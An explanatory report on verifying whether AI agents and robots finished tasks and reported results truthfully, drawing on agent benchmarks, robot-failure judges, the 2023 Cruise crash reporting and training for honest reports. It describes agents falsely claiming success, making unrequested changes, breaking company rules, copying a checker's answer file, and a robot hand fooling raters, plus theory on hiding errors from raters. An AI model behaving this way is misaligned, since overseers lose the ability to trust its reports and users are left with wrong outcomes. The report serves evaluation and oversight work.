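Agents that don't use a screen need state checks too. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty.

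ThinkingBox is a test system in which agents use tools to change business records while a simulated customer answers their questions. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each task starts from a known database, and afterwards the software compares the records with those a correct run would leave. It usually ignores the order of the tool calls, because different routes can lead to the same result. For a few tasks, a model also checks a specific point in the agent's reply, such as whether it warned that a quiet room depends on availability.

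Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports on 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the run looked finished: the agent's last message signalled completion, it had called at least one tool that changes records, and the last tool reply contained no explicit error. But the database was wrong in 99% of the failures. A field held the wrong value in 78% of them, the agent had made a change nobody asked for in 43%, and a required change was missing in 25%. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

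Overseers are most likely to miss the errors counted in the 43%. Someone who opens the booking and finds the quiet-room request may not notice that the agent also changed another record. Outside a benchmark, nobody has a complete, correct database to compare with. But software can often list every record that changed during the run, and a person can check the list for changes that don't belong.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) print several failed runs in full in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. In one, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had access to the panel. The agent then told the employee, "I've updated your access accordingly." Checking only whether the employee had access would have passed this run, because the employee had access both before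 and after, so the check had to cover the level of access.

In another run, a customer wanted more time to pay an insurance bill. The agent saw that the customer had already had two payment arrangements in 12 months, which was the limit, but granted a third. Every tool call that changed a record succeeded, and the agent accurately reported what it had done. A check that only compares the agent's report with the records will pass this run, so the overseer also has to include the company's rules among the requirements.

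Li and colleagues classify 10.3% of failures, averaged across models, as wrong updates like this one. That probably understates the problem, because a failed run goes into this category only if no earlier category fits, and most failures are classified as unresolved tool errors. The tasks and customers are synthetic, so the percentages may differ in real work.

One success doesn't show that an agent will succeed again. Microsoft ran each task 20 times, and GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks but every time on only 25%. A state check that passed yesterday is therefore weak evidence that today's run succeeded.

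### When the state is out of reach

VeriCUA's environments are unusually easy to inspect. On AndroidWorld, the verifier has full administrator access to a simulated phone. An overseer can't get that kind of access to a shop's server, which holds the record of the lamp order.

If the overseer can't read the shop's record directly, the best substitute is usually to check the order outside the agent's session, by signing in from another browser and opening it, or by looking for the confirmation email and the charge on the card. These are still displays of the record, but a newly loaded page won't contain a number left over from the agent's session. The charge is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows that the shop took money but not what it will send. If none of these sources is available, the right verdict is "can't tell".

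Access doesn't help if the check looks in the wrong place. On ScienceBoard, scripts a model had written without first inspecting the software sometimes queried the wrong location, and they marked failed runs as successful about four times as often as VeriCUA did. A check can also reject good work, for example if it looks for a photo in one folder and the camera app uses another. *VeriCUA* therefore tells its model to prefer broad searches and not to require a location the user never mentioned.

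### Keeping the verifier from changing anything

A verifier with enough access to read everything can often change everything too. If it opens an app to look for a note and the app saves a draft, the verifier has altered the evidence. VeriCUA's designers limit this risk in several ways:

- The model can choose only from a fixed list of reading operations. It can't write a script of its own.
- The software rejects inputs that could smuggle in other commands.
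- The software takes a fingerprint of the stored data it plans to read, before and after the check, and compares the two.
- On the simulated phone, the verifier works on a saved copy of the final state, so anyone can repeat the check from the same starting point.

The fingerprints reveal a change but don't prevent it, and they cover only the data that the verifier planned to read. In a company, it would be safer to give the verifier its own account with read-only access to only the relevant records. This also limits what it can leak, because a verifier that can open every customer's file to check one refund is a privacy risk even if it never changes any data.

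The agent shouldn't be able to read the checker's files. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the data company Scale AI that had to write two financial risk reports. The agent found the file of expected answers and copied the text into its reports, which passed.

### Testing the checker

The usual test of a checker, seeing whether it accepts a correct result, is weak because a checker that accepts everything would also pass.

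Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 checkers for office tasks, and all of them gave the reference answers full marks. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in the deliverables from 38 tasks. All 38 checkers still passed the corrupted versions. In 25 cases the score didn't change. In the other 13 the checker detected the wrong number, but it was one item among many, so the total score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%. The remedy is to require the key facts to be correct for a pass, so that a good score elsewhere can't make up for an error in them.

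Model judges need checking too. One judge gave a perfect financial memo only half marks. The software that prepared the memo had dropped the charts, and the judge still gave credit for chart items it couldn't see. After the researchers added a step that reads images, the memo scored 0.98. The judge then also caught a chart in which another model had drawn a loss as a gain. Judges can also be inconsistent. One gave three identical copies of a file scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. Anything that code can check exactly, such as a count or a total, is better left to code.

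For the saved note, a reasonable set of tests would look like this:

| What the checker gets | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| A saved note with the right text | Success |
| The same note under another sensible file name | Success |
| The phone as it was before the run | Fail |
| The right text on screen, not saved | Fail |
| A saved note that says "Thursday" | Fail |
| The right note, with an older note deleted | Fail |
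| Storage that the checker has no permission to read | Abstain |

The second test catches a checker that is too rigid, and the deleted note catches one that looks only at what the user asked for. The last test, which is easy to forget, catches a checker that lacks permission, since it may get an empty reply and treat that as proof that the note doesn't exist. The whole set is worth rerunning after an app update because the app may have moved its data.

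## Checking what robots and vehicles report

When a household robot reports that it has switched on a lamp, there is usually no stored record to check, so a person or a sensor has to observe the lamp itself.

A robot's images are also harder to check than screenshots. Because the camera moves, an object can drop out of the picture even though nothing has happened to it, and two images taken a second apart may show different walls. Objects hide one another, and a gripper tends to hide whatever it is holding. A robot's mistakes can also be permanent, as when it injures someone, so a check that runs after the action may come too late.

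### Switching on the lamp and reporting it

VIGIL, Chen and colleagues' test in simulated houses, measures separately whether an agent completes a task and whether it reports the result correctly. It has 1,000 episodes in eight groups of 125. Four groups each test one skill over 5 to 20 steps: pointing to a visible object, walking up to one, searching for one that is out of view, and stating an object's condition. The other four combine skills over 25 to 40 steps. For example, the agent may have to find an object and use it, or clear an obstacle first.

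The closing report must contain one of eight set words, such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed", and a program compares that word with the hidden state. Each model gets two scores:

- **W** is the share of episodes in which the task's condition holds at the end.
- **B** is the share in which the condition holds and the agent has also filed a matching report.

An agent that switches on the lamp and then wanders around until its steps run out scores on W but not on B.

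The results are clearest for tasks in which the agent only has to look at an object and report whether it is on or off, or open or closed. W is high for most models because the object starts the episode in the condition the agent has to report.

| Model | W | B | B as a share of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.2% | 90.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | 72.0% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.6% | 45.6% | 62% |

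Someone who guessed between "on" and "off" would be right half the time, so Claude Sonnet 4's 62% is not much better than guessing.

Over the whole test, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B were about equally good at acting, with W scores of 40.4% and 39.9%, but they differed widely in reporting, with B scores of 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL's main problem was that it never filed a report in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it met the task's condition. In those 201 episodes, most of its actions after meeting the condition were just moving around. An overseer would see a robot that still seemed busy and might send another one to do the same job.

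Other models had the opposite problem. The hidden state contradicted the final report in 54.0% of GPT-5.4's episodes and 69.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's, compared with 24.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had neither moved closer to its target nor changed anything relevant to the task. A log of where the robot went would probably expose many such reports, because a robot that never approached the lamp is unlikely to have switched it on.

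The gap between W and B can hide these false reports. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was only 4.1 percentage points because it completed so few tasks that it had little to report correctly. B also gives no credit to an agent that fails and honestly reports the failure. Someone choosing a robot should therefore ask for the share of false reports as well as both scores.

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents the kind of feedback a physical robot can get from its motors and joints. After each action, the agent learned whether its target was out of reach and whether something had blocked its path, but not whether the task was done.

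| Model | Change in W | Change in B | Change in false reports | Change in episodes with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

(All changes are in percentage points.)

The feedback mostly corrected the robots' movements. Telling a robot that its arm couldn't reach the lamp helps it move closer but doesn't make it look at the lamp before reporting. Gemini 3.1 Pro already reported fairly reliably, so when it completed more tasks, it also filed more correct reports. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports but rarely replaced them with correct ones. GPT-5.4 still reported falsely in more than half of its episodes.

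VIGIL is a simulation, and requiring agents to file a report may itself prompt some false ones. It also tested older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current agents.

### Judging success from a recording

With a real robot, there is no simulator to supply the right answer, so researchers often give a recording of the attempt to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of them from real robots. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, without anyone staging them or editing the recording.

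The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = (share of successes recognised + share of failures caught) / 2

A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, but scores varied a lot with the kind of evidence a task required. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.95 on one collection of deliberate errors. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a small part is properly seated.

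A score of 0.60 is of little use in practice. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 60% of good assemblies and 60% of bad ones, and the robot fails one attempt in ten. Out of 100 attempts, the judge would pass 54 good assemblies and 4 bad ones, so about 7% of the passed work would be faulty, compared with 10% before the check. It would also reject 36 good assemblies.

Adding cameras doesn't help if the model judging the robot doesn't use what they show. In one attempt, a robot had to put some grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. From one camera, the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma, the judging model, received all three views and answered that the robot had succeeded.

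A written explanation doesn't make a verdict reliable either. In another recording, an apple fell from the gripper and never reached the bowl. Gemma's reasoning included a step to verify the result, where it wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. Its reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones. Navasardyan and colleagues chose the individual cases informally, mostly from Gemma's errors, but they found the same tendency to approve that screenshot verifiers show.

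Some researchers have trained models specifically to detect and explain robot failures. For *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) altered recordings of successful attempts to produce failures, then trained a detector on them with step-by-step explanations. They report that adding the detector to a robot's control system raised success rates both in simulation and on a real robot.

Navasardyan and colleagues retested Guardian and closely reproduced its published accuracy on two collections from its developers. On the other eleven collections, it averaged 0.596, while the general-purpose model it is built on averaged 0.639. A detector can help with the robot and tasks its developers had in mind and still do badly elsewhere.

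A published accuracy figure can also be misleading. Another detector, RoboFAC-7B, had a developer-reported accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which about 80% of the attempts were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored about as well. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled 58 of the 60 as failures. Before relying on a detector, an overseer should find out how often it passes failures and rejects successes, preferably by testing it on recordings of the robot it will be judging.

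Cropping the recording to the part that matters gives a modest improvement. When Gemini 3 Flash first chose the decisive region and then judged only that region, its average rose from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but got 160 previously correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best judges gained about two percentage points at roughly three times the cost.

### How a driverless car misjudged a collision

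On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The most detailed account is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and later filed with a California regulator, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

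Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by estimating which side of the car had been hit, using the object's tracked position just before the impact. The woman was lying in the road, and only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view of the car's lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light). The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

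Because the software had recorded a side impact, it directed the car to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a lane edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. The car moved off again almost as soon as it had stopped and reached 7.7 mph.

A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't identify or track them, and it never recognised that a person was under the car. The car stopped dragging her because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car that required an immediate stop. Without this simple physical measurement, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over, according to a remark that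 others attributed to Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

In the terms used for screen agents, the lidar's partial view was a capture break, and the failure to track the legs in the camera image was a reading break. Cruise's employees were responsible for what the company said afterwards.

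### What Cruise told the authorities

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees, including some who were about to brief officials, knew that the car had dragged the woman. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video with nine camera views and then answer questions. Employees described this as letting the video speak for itself, and the briefers did not bring up the dragging themselves.

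| Audience | What Cruise said about the dragging | What the audience saw |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | That the car had stopped immediately after the impact | A clip that ended around the moment of impact |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety agency | Nothing in the meeting or in its first two written reports | A video that failed before the car moved again, then the full file that afternoon |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Nothing in the first meeting | Disputed |
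| San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials | Confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath, when asked | The full video, several times |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Nothing in the first call, and on 19 October only that the car had tried to pull over | The full video on 19 October |

According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed it at a meeting ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting said they had played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. An examination of the presenter's computer couldn't show which account was right.

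NHTSA's rules required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. The paralegal who drafted Cruise's first report said he hadn't known about the dragging, but colleagues who received the draft did know. In its second report, on 10 October, Cruise repeated the account and said there were no updates. It mentioned the dragging only in its third report, in November, after pressure from General Motors.

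The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for not fully reporting the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

It is harder to settle whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and bad judgement. But the firm interviewed no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, also points out that the firm's clients included General Motors and that it reported nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

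In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to pay $500,000 and meet other conditions in return for deferred prosecution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company can have practical reasons to settle, but this admission is stronger evidence about intent than an investigation the company commissioned.

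### Whether the video was enough

The meetings on 3 October were an unplanned test of what people learn from raw video. The video contained the essential fact, and attentive viewers could find it. When it played properly, the city officials noticed that the car had moved again and asked whether the woman was underneath it. Two Cruise employees seeing the video for the first time also noticed the movement. NHTSA discovered the dragging when it reviewed the file.

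Other viewers missed the dragging. A Cruise vice-president who watched the video with the mayor's transport adviser over a poor connection noticed that the car moved, but not that it dragged the woman. Several Cruise employees recalled that some DMV officials had looked away in shock after the first collision. The video shows nine pictures at once, so a viewer watching the other car hit the woman can easily miss what happens in another picture a few seconds later.

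People also can't tell what they have missed when a video stops early. The dragging never appeared on screen at the NHTSA meeting, yet at the end officials thanked Cruise and remarked that the video was worth a thousand words.

Cruise should therefore have described the dragging in words and supplied the video so that others could check the description. Quinn Emanuel reached much the same conclusion. An overseer who receives footage of an incident can ask for a written sequence of events, with the time and camera view for each event. The overseer should also ask for the software's logs, because video can leave out why a vehicle acted as it did. Cruise's video shows that the car moved off with the woman underneath, but it doesn't show that the software had recorded a side impact, which was the main reason the car moved.

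### Physical checks and their blind spots

No single sensor covers every way a robot can be wrong about its surroundings, so it helps to know what each one misses.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera | An object that only looks held from one side | Anything hidden from both cameras |
| Independent sensor, such as a power meter on the lamp | A lamp that is off despite a report that it is on | Everything except the one quantity it measures |
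| Contact or force reading | A gripper that closed on nothing | Whether it is holding the right object |
| Wheel or joint measurements | Movement that doesn't match the command | The reason for the mismatch |
| Stored video | The order of events, and facts missing from the report | Anything outside the frame |

A second camera is most useful when it covers what the first one can't, such as the far side of the gripper. In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. A side view would have exposed this. The grapes example shows that someone also has to compare the views. One reasonable method is to have the model judge each view separately and treat any disagreement as "can't tell" until a person checks.

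A smart plug that records only the instruction to switch on has the same flaw as the valve indicator at Three Mile Island. Measuring the current shows whether the lamp is drawing power. The measurement is still worth repeating with the lamp unplugged, in case the meter is attached to the wrong device.

Force readings could help most with assembly, where judges that rely on images do worst. Four of the collections in FailBench include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues tested judges using only images and instructions, so their results don't show how much these recordings would help. A jammed part can press back as hard as one that has clicked into place, so developers need examples of both from the same robot before they decide what reading counts as success.

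The rules for storing screenshots also apply to video. The record should include the software's own classifications and footage from every camera, since the most useful footage may come from a camera nobody expected to need, like the side camera that recorded the woman's legs.

Where a mistake could injure someone, the checks have to run before the robot's next movement. After an impact the software can't explain, it is usually safest for the machine to stay still until a sensor or a person has confirmed that nobody is under or against it. Cruise told NHTSA that its software update would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing, so the operator should decide in advance which signals force a stop, where the machine may move anyway, and who can let it start again.

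## Training agents to report accurately

The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object learned to do so from people's approval. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. Software used their choices to estimate what they wanted, and the robot practised until it scored well on that estimate. But people couldn't judge depth well in the video, so a hand in front of an object looked much like a hand around it.

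OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth, without changing the training method. The researchers also warned that the method is only as good as the raters' sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

### When raters see only part of a run

This kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard step in building chatbots. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what happens when the raters see only part of what the AI does.

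Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a run $s$, and let $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ be the value a rater would expect after seeing only the visible part. The rater can be wrong in two directions:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues average each error over an agent's runs and compare the trained agent with the best possible one. This gives them two faults:

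- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the trained agent more than the best one, and they also rate it higher.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the trained agent less than the best one, but its true performance is worse. It has given up real value to make its work look good.

Overjustification has been compared to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving what they did last week, which leaves no time to plan the coming week. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater and doesn't require intent.

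Their main theorem is that if the highest-rated behaviour differs from the truly best behaviour, the highest-rated agent must show at least one of the two faults.

### A hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on a graphics card. Success adds 10 points and a visible failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages. A failure hidden this way subtracts 6 points, because the user dislikes not being told.

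The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent stopped after the driver or it hid a failure. Let $h$ be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure. A failed run with the error showing gets its true value, $1 - 5 = -4$. A failed run with the error hidden gets

$$(1-h)\times 1 + h \times (-5) = 1 - 6h$$

Hiding the error earns a better rating when $1 - 6h > -4$, or $h < 5/6$. If the user's extra dislike of hidden failures is $r$ points instead of 1, the threshold becomes $5/(5+r)$.

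Suppose the installation works half the time:

| What the agent does after the driver | True average value | Average rating if $h$ = 0.5 | Average rating if $h$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

If a rater sees a log that mentions no failure and thinks there is a 50% chance the agent left one out, the rater's scores still reward hiding failures. The incentive disappears only when the rater is more than 83% sure that the agent left one out.

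A rater that suspicious can also train the agent to make worse choices. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop, which has a value of 1, rather than try openly, which averages −2.5. But if $h$ is 0.9, the rater scores stopping at −4.4, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail. This problem is called overjustification. In a companion example, the agent fills the log with detail the user doesn't want, because the rater would otherwise assume it had done nothing.

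### How far the theory reaches

The theory assumes that a rater's chance of preferring one run rises smoothly with the difference in expected value, that feedback is unlimited, and that the agent sees everything. Real people are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. They tested the thresholds with a simulated rater, so the close match confirms their algebra but doesn't show how people behave. They cite two other sets of experiments from 2024 as evidence from real language models.

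The theory also assumes that the rater's view depends only on what happened, not on what the agent says about it. But an agent that writes its own final report doesn't need a special command to hide an error, since it can leave the error out. This probably makes the problem worse.

One possible remedy is to give the training software information about what the raters can see and what they believe. In four small tests, this led to the best behaviour three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those results to luck. But in the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so ratings can't reveal whether the user cares about the difference. A real developer also wouldn't know what each rater believes.

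*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. Developers usually can't read an agent's beliefs, so they can't directly reward it for reporting them. But they can reward it for saying what is true, which makes saying what it believes its best strategy. The paper's example is a football referee who is rewarded for every call that an infallible video review later confirms. The referee should make honest calls, even though some will be wrong. Honesty may still be the best strategy if the reviewer makes random mistakes, but the CUDA rater's mistakes consistently favour the hidden failure.

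It is harder to show that training has had this effect on current agents. *CURA* (2026) compared two computer-use agents on the same 361 tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 113 tasks and declared failure 142 times. The much stronger Qwen3.7-plus completed 290 and never declared failure. It wrongly claimed success in 64 of its 71 failed runs (90%), compared with 118 of 248 (48%) for UI-TARS. *CURA* links the difference to capability, but the two models were also trained differently.

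Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could produce false claims of completeness. Evaluators may rate a report that admits a gap below one that claims to be complete, which penalises honesty. Or the training tasks may be so easy that agents always do the work they report, so they never learn the difference between doing the work and claiming to have done it.

### Teaching agents to look first

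Jin and colleagues, who sorted agents' errors into failures of perception and reasoning, also tried to reduce those errors. They took 9,000 examples from public collections and had a larger model write out the reasoning for each in a fixed order: observe, orient, decide, act. The agent lists the relevant evidence on the screen, relates it to the task, works out the next step and acts. It also checks that the action fits its reasoning and writes a short summary of the step.

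The agents learned first by imitating the examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which they tried steps and received rewards. The table shows what each part contributed for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find the right element on high-resolution screens from professional software.

| Training | Responses with hallucinations | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
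| None | 41.3% | 43.8% |
| Imitation, without the fixed order | 35.8% | 39.6% |
| Imitation, with the fixed order | 29.1% | 41.6% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 21.7% | 48.8% |

The fixed order clearly reduced hallucinations, but imitation alone made the model worse at finding elements. The full training also more than halved the hallucination rates of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GUI-Owl-7B. All these rates come from a single AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

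The training rewarded only the format of the reasoning and the choice of action, so an agent that miscounted the flights on a page but clicked the right one would still receive the full reward. The training probably still makes descriptions more accurate, since a model that reads the screen well chooses better actions.

### Teaching agents to stop or decline

An agent that can't see what it needs should say so or go back. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained a phone agent to do this with "traps". They made the traps from ordinary steps by covering part of the screen, altering its content or changing the goal, so that the original action no longer made sense.

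The agent's success rate rose from 13.9% to 80.2% on traps and from 60.4% to 65.6% on ordinary steps. Training on ordinary steps alone brought the success rate on traps to only 16.8%, so agents don't seem to learn when to stop just by getting better at the task.

Stopping is awkward to teach with the usual method, which has the model try the same step several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average. A decision to stop is either right or wrong, so all the attempts often get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Hu and colleagues add an imaginary 0 and an imaginary 1 to each group of scores. If eight attempts all score 0, the average becomes 0.1 and every attempt counts as slightly bad. This change and another to the size of the updates together raised the trap score by about two percentage points.

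Results were worse on unfamiliar data. Hu and colleagues trained the agent on one collection of phone tasks and tested it on another, then swapped the two. The trap score still rose, from 7.5% to 76.7% in one test and from 16.8% to 51.7% in the other, but success on ordinary steps fell from 53.3% to 35.1% and from 61.5% to 50.7%, respectively.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that describe images they never received. Ordinary training does little to discourage this. If the question gives away the answer, a model can score almost as well without using the image. Training examples also don't include missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't penalise made-up descriptions.

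Their method first trains the model to match questions with the right images. It then presents each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from a different field. The model has to answer the first and decline the other three. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs:

| Test image | What the model did wrong | Before | After |
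|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answered as if the image supported it | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different field | Answered as if the image supported it | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same field | Answered as if the image supported it | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Unsupported answers became less common in all ten models tested. The downside varied widely between training runs, and one version of another model declined to answer 44% of the time when it had the right image.

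Most of the improvement came from training on the unsuitable images. When Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only the right images, its rate of unsupported answers rose from 45% to 96%. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right images left the rate at 77%. A developer therefore can't fix unsupported answers by teaching a model to say "I don't know" in general.

The weakest result matters most for computer use, because an out-of-date screenshot of a shopping cart looks much like a current one. The tests used photographs, documents and medical images, so nobody knows how well the method would work for agents.

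### Rewarding honest reports

Some gains in reporting accuracy don't require training. Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers after tool failures by adding one sentence to the prompt, and the same sentence worked unchanged in three other agent frameworks. None of the nine production prompts they examined included instructions for handling a tool failure. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) also found fewer unsupported claims of success when agents had to report their evidence in a set structure.

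Training could go further by rewarding the report itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version. After the model answers, it receives another message requesting a "confession" that lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so and what the model was unsure about. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty. Nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to misbehaving keeps any reward the misbehavior earned.

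In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then wrote in its confession that it had missed the requirement.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess 4.4% of the time. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, so the share of failures that went unconfessed is probably higher. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to reward both answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. The experiments were small, and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

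Almost all the missed confessions came from unclear instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Confessions should therefore help when an agent knows the lamp is out of stock and leaves that out of the final report, but not when it has mistaken a wish-list banner for a cart confirmation. They also don't correct the original report, so someone has to request and read the confession.

Yang and colleagues recommend scoring an agent's report separately from its work. An evaluator could write three reports on the same finished work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the task but different credit for the report. Including the hedged report makes sense because an agent that ends every run with "this may not have worked" never makes a false claim but tells the overseer nothing useful.

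Agents may also learn to evade an imperfect detector of false claims. In a system called Qwen-AgentWorld, for example, a model learned to insert assurances of success that raised its scores without making it more accurate. No one has yet tested whether rewarding faithful reports works without harming task performance.

### Agents that collect their own proof

In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained phone agents to prove that they had finished their tasks. At the end of a run, the agent picks a few of its steps, and the software sends a judge the action and resulting screen from each. The agent chooses the steps but can't write or edit what the judge sees. It can also take extra steps to get better proof. For example, after clicking "Add extension" in a browser, it can look for the new icon in the toolbar, because the dialog closing doesn't show that the installation worked.

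The judge sees only the exhibits and the agent's closing message, and must assume that anything not shown didn't happen, which is a good rule for overseers too. The agent gets 0.2 points for presenting relevant evidence, even if it shows that the task failed, and another 0.8 for proving that the task succeeded.

The smaller Qwen3 model's success rate on 138 phone tasks rose from 10.1% to 36.2%. Fine-tuning on existing solutions to the same training tasks, without the evidence step, raised it to 19.6%. By the end of training, the agents submitted about 1.5 exhibits per run. But Cai and colleagues didn't measure how often the agents' claims were false, and the agents read text descriptions of the screen instead of screenshots.

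The rewards also leave a gap. Suppose an agent knows it has failed, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of false claims. Admitting failure with relevant evidence earns 0.2. Claiming success with relevant evidence earns $0.2 + 0.8f$ on average, so honesty never pays better. A developer could close the gap by subtracting a penalty $c$ for each false claim the judge rejects. Honesty then pays if

$$c > \frac{0.8f}{1-f}$$

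A penalty of about 0.04 is enough if the judge accepts 5% of false claims, but it has to be about 0.47 if the judge accepts 37%, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on desktop tasks. A penalty that large would also discourage true claims if the judge tends to reject good work. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that treating an imperfect evaluator's verdicts as the truth can bias training.

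### Fixing the agent or checking it

The best argument for training agents to report accurately is that they have information nobody else can easily get. In the aquarium task, if the agent had said plainly that it estimated the youth price, reviewers would have known exactly what to check. Better reporting also helps where the overseer can't inspect the state, and it leaves fewer false reports to catch.

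But even an honest agent can only report what it observed, so its report can be wrong if its last screenshot is out of date. An overseer also can't tell from a report whether the training worked. In *CURA*, 81% of one agent's success claims were true, compared with 45% of the other's, and only checking the results revealed this.

Independent evidence works regardless of why a report is wrong, and it doesn't require trusting the model. But the agent keeps making false reports, overseers can't check some state, and, as *VeriCUA* points out, recordings can't show what nobody captured. If a developer rewards the agent for passing the check, the agent may also learn to pass it without doing the task, as the robot hand did.

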